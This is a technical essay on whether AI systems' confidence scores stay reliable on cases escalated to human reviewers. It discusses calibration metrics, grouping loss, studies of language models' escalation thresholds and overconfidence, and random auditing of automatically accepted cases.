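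The accepted set has a narrower range than the escalated set but a higher AUROC, so a narrow range is only part of the explanation. The mean matters too. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) compares two populations whose risks each span only 0.02. The AUROC is 0.668 when the risks run from 0 to 0.02 and 0.507 when they run from 0.49 to 0.51, although the risk estimates are perfect in both populations. A low AUROC among escalated cases can therefore come from the cases themselves.

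The same is true of the Brier score. An answer with a true chance c of being right has an expected squared error of c(1 − c) even when the system reports exactly c. That is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.0475 at 0.95. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes Murphy's standard split of the score into miscalibration, minus the spread of outcome rates across confidence levels, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. For the escalated set this gives 0 − 0.0075 + 0.2275 = 0.220, so the score reflects uncertainty about the outcomes, slightly reduced by the spread, and no fault in the self-assessments. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) reports that biased predictions of osteoporosis get a better median score (0.064) than perfect predictions of another outcome (0.168).

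A fairer test is how much the confidence scores improve on giving every case in a set that set's average figure. They cut the Brier score by 3.3% in the escalated set, from 0.2275 to 0.220, by 3.7% in the accepted set, and by 11% over all cases. By this measure, the confidence scores are almost equally informative in the two sets, and much less informative within either set than over all cases.

### A test on reasoning models

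None of this helps a reviewer whose system is badly calibrated. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether confidence matches accuracy on both sides of a threshold. They used nine open reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. All nine attempted two sets of maths problems, and six also attempted three sets of general and scientific questions, which made 36 combinations of model and dataset. Each combination had 1,000 questions. They used 40% of these for calibration and the rest for testing.

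Their method needs no answer key. The model answers each calibration question at least twice, and the researchers record whether the answers agree. Agreement on a single question is weak evidence, but with hundreds of questions the researchers can fit a rising step function from the model's raw score to the observed rate of agreement (isotonic regression). After calibration, the model answers each new question only once. One version of the method recalibrates token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its response. Another first learns a new score from the model's internal activity and then recalibrates that score.

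The table gives averages over the 36 combinations. Calibration error here is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
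| Confidence stated by the model | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same method trained on correct answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 further responses | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Recalibration cut the error of the token probabilities by about two thirds and barely changed their AUROC, as expected from a correction that preserves the scores' ranking.

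Zollo and colleagues then had the system withhold between 5% and 90% of its answers, starting with the least confident, and compared average confidence with accuracy separately for the withheld and the remaining answers. With the learned and recalibrated score, average confidence stayed close to accuracy in both groups at every withholding rate. Token probabilities and stated confidence were much further from accuracy.

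This is what the proof predicts for a score that is nearly calibrated. The comparison is a lenient one, however, because overconfidence in some rejected answers can cancel underconfidence in others. The remaining calibration error was also uneven, at 0.045 on the maths problems and 0.123 on the other questions, where the models were wrong far more often. (How confidence holds up on harder material is the subject of a later section.)

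### One score for different kinds of case

A perfectly calibrated score can still hide predictable errors. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, imagine a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them. All its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet a reviewer who noticed the pattern could pick out every wrong answer.

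Dey and colleagues split the squared error of any confidence score into the randomness of the outcomes, the information the score leaves out, and the mismatch between scores and frequencies. Adjusting the score corrects only the mismatch. If the imaginary system had first reported 0.9, lowering it to 0.8 would improve the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from information the score leaves out, because the type of question fully determines the outcome.

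This qualifies the defence of the Brier score given above. The running example assumes that confidence equals the true chance in each case, so the score of 0.220 in the escalated set did not reflect any error in the system's confidence. In a real queue, part of such a score may come from ignorance that a better self-assessment would remove. An engineer cannot determine how large that part is from the Brier score or a calibration test.

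Statisticians call the hidden part *grouping loss*. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that some answers with the same score are more likely to be correct than the score indicates and others are less likely, and these errors cancel out. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated the loss for neural networks that classify images and text, and found large differences among cases with the same score even after recalibration. For one image classifier, ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss.

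Escalation does not upset this averaging, because cases with the same score are either all escalated or all not escalated. But reviewers usually see at least the system's answer along with the score. Suppose that half of the answers given at 0.7 are "cancer" and right 50% of the time, while the other half are "clear" and right 90% of the time. The average is 70%, so the score is calibrated, but a reviewer who sees a scan marked "cancer, 70%" has an answer that is right only 50% of the time.

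Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, studied systems that judge how well a search result matches a query. After calibrating the systems, they grouped predictions of similar confidence and measured how far accuracy departed from confidence for each predicted label. Across six datasets, the average gap between the best and worst labels ranged from 6.6 to 60.8 percentage points. When they shuffled the labels at random, the gap rarely exceeded 3.0 to 8.1 points, depending on the dataset. The dataset with the largest gap, from Amazon product searches, had an expected calibration error of only 0.021.

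Their classifiers were deliberately simple, and a single unusual label can produce the most extreme gap, so a stronger system might have smaller gaps. Correcting for the gaps also takes little work. Tae and Lee fitted a separate curve from confidence to accuracy for each label. When the system then kept only the more reliable half of its predictions, 78.0% of them were right, up from 72.8%. A single fixed correction for each label was enough to reach 77.7%.

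The main figure in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* is misleading, although it appears to show an even worse failure. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. Their main model had an average calibration error of 2.08 percentage points overall and 49.20 points among patients who had the condition in question. They conclude that the model is severely miscalibrated for rarer conditions.

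However, the 49.20 comes from dividing patients by their true condition, which nobody knows when the case arrives. Even a perfectly calibrated model does badly on this test. If 10% of patients have a condition and the model gives everyone a 10% risk, its estimate is 90 points too low for every patient who has it. Tae and Lee's test is more relevant to a reviewer because it divides cases by the predicted label, which the reviewer can see.

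Lechuga López and colleagues also found that setting uncertain cases aside could make performance worse on the cases that remained. The main model's AUROC for telling patients with a condition from patients without it was 0.739 over all patients, but averaged 0.705 as the researchers withheld increasing numbers of uncertain cases. Poor calibration may contribute to this drop, but the drop can occur without it. In the running example, which has no calibration error, the AUROC falls from 0.72 over all cases to 0.69 over the accepted ones. (The two kinds of AUROC coincide when a condition is so rare that the model predicts "absent" for everyone.) Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, even though it more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.88 points. The study is a good reason to check how a system performs on the cases it keeps, but it provides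 little evidence about whether a reviewer can believe the risk shown on an escalated case.

A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, addresses hidden differences between groups by requiring confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of topics that includes medicine, so that a user can trust the score on average across medical questions. The two-line proof also works within each group, so escalating cases based on the score preserves multicalibration too. The guarantee covers only the listed groups, so the list for a review queue should include whatever the reviewer can see at a glance, starting with the system's answer.

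### Evidence about the low-confidence region

A low calibration error over all cases does not guarantee a low one on the escalated cases. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) used temperature scaling to reduce a model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted class. In one setting, the system withheld a fifth of the records, 144 in all, for people to review. Because the error is an average over all records, it could be 0.033 overall but 0.165 on the withheld records, if the model were perfectly calibrated on the rest. Nothing suggests that the error was concentrated this way, but only a separate measurement on the withheld records could rule it out.

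Such measurements need unsure cases with known correct answers, and a test set contains few of these when the system is usually confident. If the system is unsure about 5% of cases, a test set of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. If it is right on about 60% of those 50, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 percentage points on either side. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 370 unsure cases, and so a test set of about 7,400.

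Recalibration can determine whether a system defers a particular question. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stated a confidence of 0.90 in its answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Recalibration lowered this to 0.696, below the threshold of 0.702, so the system deferred the question. Deferral was the right decision because the answer was wrong, but the margin of 0.006 is far smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of this kind.

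The shortage eases once a system is in use, because reviewers return a verdict on every escalated case. As long as the reviewers are usually right, an organisation that keeps those verdicts can check directly whether the system is correct in about 60% of the escalated cases where it reported 60% confidence.

Before labels are available, engineers often rely on a substitute, such as the agreement among a model's answers that Zollo and colleagues use. They show that the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the gap between confidence and agreement. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree perfectly, so its recalibrated confidence will be high even though the answers are wrong.

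Dey and colleagues prove a general limit on methods that learn from a substitute without labels from the population in question. Two populations can look identical to the engineer even though answers with the same score are right 50% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Whatever accuracy the engineer assigns to that score will be off by at least 10 percentage points in one of them.

Recalibration can also increase error when the cases change. Zollo and colleagues calibrated on some languages or datasets and tested on others. The learned score still did best among the methods that need only one response, with an average error of 0.110 against 0.175 for raw token probabilities. But when they recalibrated token probabilities on one set of maths problems and applied the result to the other, the average error was 0.140, compared with 0.101 without recalibration.

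### Calibration as a basis for teamwork

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person and a system are both calibrated and works out what happens when they share a task. It defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. If all cases form one group, a calibrated predictor gives every case the same average figure, like the system that always reports 0.8. If each case is its own group, confidence equals the true chance, as in the running example. Most real predictors fall between these two.

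If each case goes entirely to one party, both keep their calibration, because whoever decides does so alone. The result then depends on the rule that assigns the cases. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule minimises errors only if it distinguishes cases finely enough to find those where the person is more likely to be right. This becomes harder as the person becomes more expert. If the person also relies on something the system cannot observe, such as years of knowing a patient, the rule will generally send some cases to the wrong party. Reviewers can thus learn from a calibrated confidence of 0.6 how often such answers are right, but not whether they would do better.

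Good calibration does not always help when reviewers see the system's answer and combine it with their own judgment, as many do. Nalisnick and colleagues examined a method that combines the two by Bayes' rule, using a record of which mistakes people tend to make. The method assumes that, for any correct answer, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If both look at the same picture, they are likely to respond to the same features, and the method counts that evidence twice. In tests with 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people, the combination was most accurate with a version of the model whose own calibration error was 0.22, although several better-calibrated versions were available.

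The result was different when the model and the person had separate information. In a simulated diagnosis of skin lesions, the model saw only the image, and the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion. The best-calibrated model then gave the best results on every measure when combined with the simulated person. Similarly, a radiologist who can look up earlier scans or speak to the patient can add that knowledge to a calibrated confidence of 0.6, but one who only looks again at the image the system has already analysed may be counting the same evidence twice.

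## The view that the worst self-assessments are never escalated

If a system reports a confidence of 0.5 on cases it gets right half the time, its self-assessment is accurate, and the people who receive those cases are correctly warned that the answers are doubtful. If it reports 0.95 on the same cases, its self-assessment is badly wrong, and nobody checks the answers because 0.95 is above the escalation threshold. Self-assessments may therefore be least reliable in the cases that are not escalated, since a system mostly escalates cases where it has noticed a problem.

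The argument from confident errors applies only to systems that are overconfident when they report high confidence, a problem reviewers cannot detect from the cases escalated to them.

### Forty cases that nobody checks

Suppose the hypothetical system receives 40 more cases and reports a confidence of 0.95 on each, when its true chance of being right is 0.5. It acts on all 40 and gets about 20 wrong. Its confidence is 45 percentage points too high in these cases but exactly right in the 600 it escalated, so a reviewer who compared confidence with results only in those 600 would not detect the overconfidence.

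The problem also has little effect on the usual summary figures. The expected calibration error over all 1,040 cases is 40 × 0.45 / 1,040, or 0.017, about a third of the best average in the tests by Zollo and colleagues. The share of right answers in the accepted set falls from 90% to 86%. But the total loss rises from 800 to 900, because each of the 20 errors adds as much loss as five reviews, while escalating the 40 cases would have added only 40.

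Researchers sometimes call such cases *unknown unknowns*. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) credits the idea to Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost and gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. The classifier labels a light-furred dog "cat" with high confidence because every light-furred animal in its training data was a cat.

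Confidence can also be too low, and the largest possible underestimates occur in escalated cases. Suppose that confidence in the running example, like the true chances, stays between 0.5 and 1. The system can then overrate itself by up to 50 percentage points in an accepted case but only 30 in an escalated one. The limits for underrating are 20 points in an accepted case and 50 in an escalated one. The largest possible misjudgment is therefore 50 points in both sets.

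Overrating a case can do more harm than underrating it, however. If the system escalates a case it would certainly have got right, it wastes one review. If it acts on a case where its true chance of being right is 0.5, the expected harm is equivalent to 2.5 reviews, which is 1.5 more than escalating would have used. Reviewers also see the underrated cases and can report that the system escalates too much, but nobody can report the overrated ones because the system acts on them without review.

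### How eight language models decide

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models overrate or underrate themselves when they have to choose between acting and escalating. They asked eight models about recorded outcomes: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated more highly. An answer was right if it matched the record.

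Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario, gave a one-sentence reason and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Most scenarios included a signal, a sentence on how well a simple rule predicted cases of that kind (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). The signal indicated to the model roughly how likely it was to be right, so the researchers could see what it did at a known level of accuracy. They ran 250 scenarios for each condition.

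From these choices they inferred two numbers that the models never stated. The first was each model's *implicit threshold*. They fitted a straight line to the model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. The second was the model's estimate of its own accuracy, which they inferred by removing the signal and comparing the new escalation rate with the same line. If a model now escalated 30% of cases, and the line showed 30% at an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate.

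| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91%; mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100%; Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. Nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an organisation that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points without changing its instructions.

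The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

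These results partially support the view. Overconfidence was about twice as common as underconfidence, but GPT-5-mini's largest misjudgment was an underestimate, which makes escalation more likely. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated itself the most but still escalated more than half of its cases, so most of its overrated answers would have reached a reviewer. The view assumes that a system acts when its confidence is high, but Mixtral often escalated even then.

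The method is also indirect. When the signal is absent, it attributes any change in escalation to the model's belief about its accuracy, although the change might have other causes. Because the estimates describe groups of cases, they can't show which individual answers a model overrated.

Another test used the Moral Machine survey, in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Without a signal, Qwen3.5-9B matched people's choices only 52% of the time, and it escalated 71% of the dilemmas despite having one of the lowest implicit thresholds elsewhere. So even a model that usually acts rather than escalating can identify a type of question it should leave to people.

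### Teaching the rule without the self-knowledge

The researchers then tried to correct the models' behaviour. They assumed that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 0.75 the best threshold, and counted how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and a statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
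| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Both models did best when they were given the costs and allowed to reason about them.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. The training used worked examples that take the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model chose correctly almost every time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

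Without the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but training had not taught it how to estimate its accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates how well it did, because it includes tests where almost any invented figure leads to the right choice. If an error counts as 50 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold for acting is 0.98, and a model that believes it is 80% accurate will correctly escalate. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is 0.75, only 48% to 68% of the model's choices were right. An invented accuracy of 80% is just high enough for it to act there, so it kept cases that it should have escalated.

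### Wrong answers at high confidence

Other studies look at confidence in individual answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading AI companies on questions whose evidence was hard to find among other material. Under the original scoring, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. A provisional recheck of which answers were wrong lowered the 72% to about 50%. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT answered 6.7% of all legal cases wrongly with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI.

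Figures like these show unreliable self-assessment only if there are more confident errors than the reported confidence predicts. A system that reports 0.95 on everything and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it makes all its errors at high confidence. The original running example has 10 errors above 0.9, and none of them reflects a bad self-assessment. *Clean Scores* allows the comparison for OpenAI's model, which reported a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, so it made about nine times as many errors as its confidence implied.

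Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability of success for each. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. Some overconfidence is expected from this design, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates is likely to pick many where the estimate is too high.

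*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) examines what happens when irrelevant text misleads a model on a problem it rates as easy. Thirty-eight models repeatedly answered two versions of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. One version of each problem contained a red herring, an irrelevant passage of typically 37 words that left the solution unchanged. The red herrings cut the models' accuracy from 59% to 46%. In separate calls, the models rated the difficulty of the original problems from 1 to 10 without solving them.

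| Model's own difficulty rating | Right without red herring | Right with red herring | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| 7.6 to 9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

The red herring hurt performance most on the problems that the models had rated easiest. This is partly because a model that never solves the original version of a problem can't do worse when the red herring is added. Models had failed every attempt at the original version in 42% of the hardest-rated combinations of model and problem, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated. When Akimitsu excluded all the combinations with no successful attempts at the original, the pattern weakened and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

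The table also shows that models were right more often on the problems they rated easiest than on those they rated hardest, even with the red herring. But difficulty ratings would be a weak basis for escalation. Escalating the hardest-rated group, which holds 17% of the combinations, would catch about 27% of the errors on the original problems and about 22% of those on the red-herring versions.

The form of a misled answer did not reveal the error. Models explained their answers about as often with the red herring as without it, and the answers followed from the stated reasoning 85% of the time with it, against 86% without. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. Akimitsu adds that reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model rates as routine. The experiment had no reviewers, but this would be true by design in any system that uses such ratings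 to decide what to escalate.

### The cost of keeping errors out

An engineer could respond by raising the threshold until few errors get through. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate the downside of doing this. They reviewed published tests of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. For short biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, the range was only 0.68 to 0.72.

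They then simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They gave right answers higher confidence on average but let the two groups overlap, as in real models, and recalibrated the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the system had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28%, and the share of right answers discarded became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

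The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system no longer answers. For every 100 questions, the simulated system keeps 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. A system that needed 95% accuracy on the questions it answers would have to decline even more questions.

In a system that escalates, the other 59 answers go to a person. About 20 are wrong and 39 are right. The right answers are not lost, but someone has to spend time confirming them. The simulation shows how much human checking it takes to keep errors out of the accepted set. It does not show that the worst self-assessments are in that set, because its scores are calibrated by construction and its confident answers are wrong no more often than their scores predict.

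Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express doubt in words that match their internal uncertainty, so that people can still use a doubtful answer. They grant that this does not help with what they call honest mistakes, where a model is sure of its answer and wrong. The only remedy they see for those mistakes is to give the model more knowledge.

### Where most errors end up

Defenders of the original claim can accept all this and reply that confident errors are rare, though each one is worse. In the running example with the 40 extra cases, 210 of the system's 270 errors (78%) still reach the reviewer.

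Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar division in a real model. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the internal activity of Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, whether each of its answers was right. When they set the threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers were right, the system accepted 62% of all answers. The errors it let through were about 3% of all answers. In the queue, 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so the queue contained about 84% of the errors.

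This result depends on having a good score. When Alves and Vermeersch had the same model state its own confidence, it used only eight different values, and the AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. A threshold of 0.5 on that score accepted almost every answer, including most of the wrong ones. The trained classifier also lost some of its value on six new sets of questions. With its threshold fixed at 0.5, 88% of the accepted answers were right, down from 95%, so the error rate among answers that nobody would check had more than doubled. (Nearly all the original questions came from one dataset, in which the answer appears in a passage the model has just read.)

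Errors in the accepted set matter even when a large share of errors is in the queue, because reviewers can correct only what they see. In the running example, the queue contains 210 errors and the accepted set contains 60. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue, 42 remain, so most of the errors that survive review come from the accepted set.

The low error rate of an accepted set may also hide cases that the system handles badly. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models that search the web to fill gaps in a database of corporate events. With automatic acceptance of low-risk records, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 72.7% of records with an error rate of 3.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 65.7% with an error rate of 2.5%. But most accepted records were negatives, where the correct answer is that there was no event to report. Of the few accepted positives, 44% to 71% were wrong, depending on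 the model. Like the intensive-care figures in the previous section, this comparison groups cases by their correct answers, which nobody knows in advance, so it overstates how badly the models judged themselves. The 3.7% error rate would still be a poor guide for an organisation that needs the database to record events correctly.

### Why the audit has to be random

The organisation usually never learns the right answers to the cases the system handles confidently, so it usually can't check the reply that confident errors are rare. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) identifies this as the *selective-labels problem*, in which the system's own estimate determines whether anyone finds out if that estimate was correct. In the running example, the queue looks the same with or without the 40 hidden cases.

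Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a bank that lets software approve or block payments can be unable to tell from its records whether any of the software's current decisions are right. The records contain past scores, past reviews and the outcomes known so far. Deng describes two possible worlds in which these records are identical, but every current automated decision is right in one and wrong in the other. Any guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption about the outcomes the bank has not seen.

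The obvious substitutes for checking accepted cases can all miss errors. An organisation can wait for errors to come to light, but some never do. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a single AI agent system, acknowledges that it could include only failures that had eventually been noticed. Reviewers can check the accepted cases with the lowest confidence, but in the running example those are just above 0.8, while the cases with hidden errors are at 0.95. A test set with known answers helps only if it contains the same kinds of case, and problems such as a new scanner arise after the test.

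A second model is not a reliable check either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and when models from the two companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that agreement between models can't replace a check by someone who knows the answer.

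A random audit avoids these gaps because every accepted case has a known chance of being checked, however confident the system is. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on this, in which reviewers check every case below the threshold and each case above it with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, each error found in a spot check counts as 20 in the estimated total. In the running example with the hidden cases, reviewers would check about 22 of the 440 accepted cases and find about three errors, which scales up to the true total of 60. A single batch is too small to rely on, since finding two errors would have given an estimate of 40, and finding five would have given 100.

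Gibbs and colleagues also use the spot checks to adjust the threshold. Suppose the aim is to miss no more than 10% of all errors, and each accepted case has a 5% chance of being spot-checked. Each error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17 steps, and each error found in the queue lowers it by a tenth of a step. The threshold therefore holds steady when reviewers find 170 errors in the queue for every one in the spot checks. Each spot-checked error stands for 20 accepted errors, 19 of them unchecked. Together with the 170 in the queue, that makes 190 errors, of which 19, or 10%, are missed.

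They prove that the share of missed errors differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η is the size of a step, γ is the spot-check probability and n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.05, the system has to make 2,400 errors before the bound shrinks to 5 percentage points. As γ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so the guarantee disappears if nobody checks accepted cases. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the confidence scores, but it does assume that the reviewer is always right.

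An audit gives an answer sooner if it concentrates on the cases where the system is most confident. The running example now has 240 cases with confidence between 0.9 and 1. If the confidence in that band were accurate, 100 random checks would find about five errors, and would find ten or more only about 3% of the time. With the hidden cases included, the expected number is 12 or 13. The audit can check different bands at different rates, as long as each rate is known and above zero.

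When an audit reveals too many errors, someone still has to find out what the bad cases have in common. Dey and colleagues found a group of 510 answers from a Qwen model with an average confidence of 0.92, of which only about 1% were right. Nobody had anticipated this kind of failure. Almost all the answers were 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which suggests that a length limit had cut them off. A simple rule on length could then identify nearly all of them, so reviewers no longer needed to look for them.

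Auditing takes up the time that automation was meant to save. Deng simulated audits on three public datasets of financial crime. Sparse audits delayed automation because evidence accumulated slowly, while intensive ones eventually added more work than they saved. On a dataset of cryptocurrency transactions, the system could decide 81.3% of cases automatically, but analysts still had to look at 43.1% of all cases. They spent more time checking the system's decisions than deciding the remaining cases.

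## How the rule that selects cases changes the answer

The three views disagree partly because they sort cases differently. People who say that a system misjudges itself on hard cases mean the cases it was unlikely to get right. The proof that escalation preserves calibration is about the cases where the system *reported* low confidence. These groups only partly overlap, because a system sometimes reports high confidence on a hard case and low confidence on an easy one. Organisations may also escalate for other reasons, such as a reviewer's special skill or a conflict between a system's answer and its own check of that answer. Each rule selects a different sample, and the system's confidence can be accurate in one and badly off in another.

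### Low confidence and true difficulty

Suppose that a system's true chances of being right average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system can't observe these chances, so it makes a raw estimate of each one. The estimate equals the true chance plus random noise, which is unrelated to the true chance and also has a standard deviation of 0.1. (The figures below assume that both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and they ignore the few values that would fall above 1.)

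A raw estimate of 0.60 can come from a hard case or from an ordinary case where noise lowered the estimate. This estimate is 0.15 below the average of 0.75. On average, the share of that shortfall that is real equals the variance of the true chances divided by the variance of the estimates, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2. The mean true chance is therefore 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, so the system is right 67.5% of the time when its raw estimate is 0.60 and is underconfident by 7.5 points. When its raw estimate is 0.90, it is right 82.5% of the time and overconfident by the same amount. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

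An engineer can calibrate the system by moving each estimate halfway towards 0.75, so a raw estimate of 0.60 becomes a report of 0.675. For cases whose true chance is 0.60, the noise cancels out and the raw estimates average 0.60, so the corrected reports average 0.675. The calibrated system is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points on these hard cases.

| | Cases reported at 0.60 | Cases with a true chance of 0.60 |
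|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | Right 67.5% of the time: underconfident by 7.5 points | Mean report 0.60: no bias |
| Corrected reports | Right 60% of the time: no bias | Mean report 0.675: overconfident by 7.5 points |

If a system sometimes misjudges its chances, it will look biased when cases are grouped by the reported chance, s, by the true chance, t, or both. A correction can remove the bias from both groupings only by making every report exactly right. If cases reported at s have a mean true chance of s, the average of s × t equals the average of s². If cases with a true chance of t have a mean report of t, the average of s × t also equals the average of t². When both conditions hold, the average of (s − t)² is zero, so the report equals the true chance in every case.

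Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced a contradiction in psychology to how researchers had grouped people's judgments. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions had grouped judgments by objective probability and found people too cautious. Researchers studying calibration had grouped them by stated probability and found people overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They also reproduced both with a model in which stated probabilities are true judgments disturbed by random error.

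The same thing happens in the example if the engineer moves the raw estimates only a quarter of the way towards 0.75. Answers reported at 0.90 are then right 85% of the time, so the system looks overconfident. But the mean report is about 0.86 for cases where the true chance of being right is 0.90, so the system also looks too cautious.

The correction matters a lot for a system that escalates cases when its confidence is below 0.8. With raw estimates, the system acts on 36% of its cases, with an average confidence of about 0.90, and gets 82% of them right. On the cases it escalates, its average confidence is 0.67 and 71% of its answers are right. So its self-assessments are worse on the cases that nobody checks, even without a hidden group of bad cases like the 40 in the previous section. With corrected estimates, the system escalates 76% of its cases, and its average confidence on them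 matches the share it gets right, at 72%.

Some organisations select cases by difficulty, as Meta does when it reserves its most complex decisions for people. Suppose a bank knows that its system is right on only 60% of a certain type of payment and sends all such payments to analysts. If the confidence score doesn't account for payment type, even the corrected reports will average 0.675 on these payments, and analysts who believe them will trust the system too much. The bank can easily fix this by telling its analysts the 60% figure. When a threshold alone selects the cases, reviewers can't make such a correction because they see the system's report but never the true chance that it is right.

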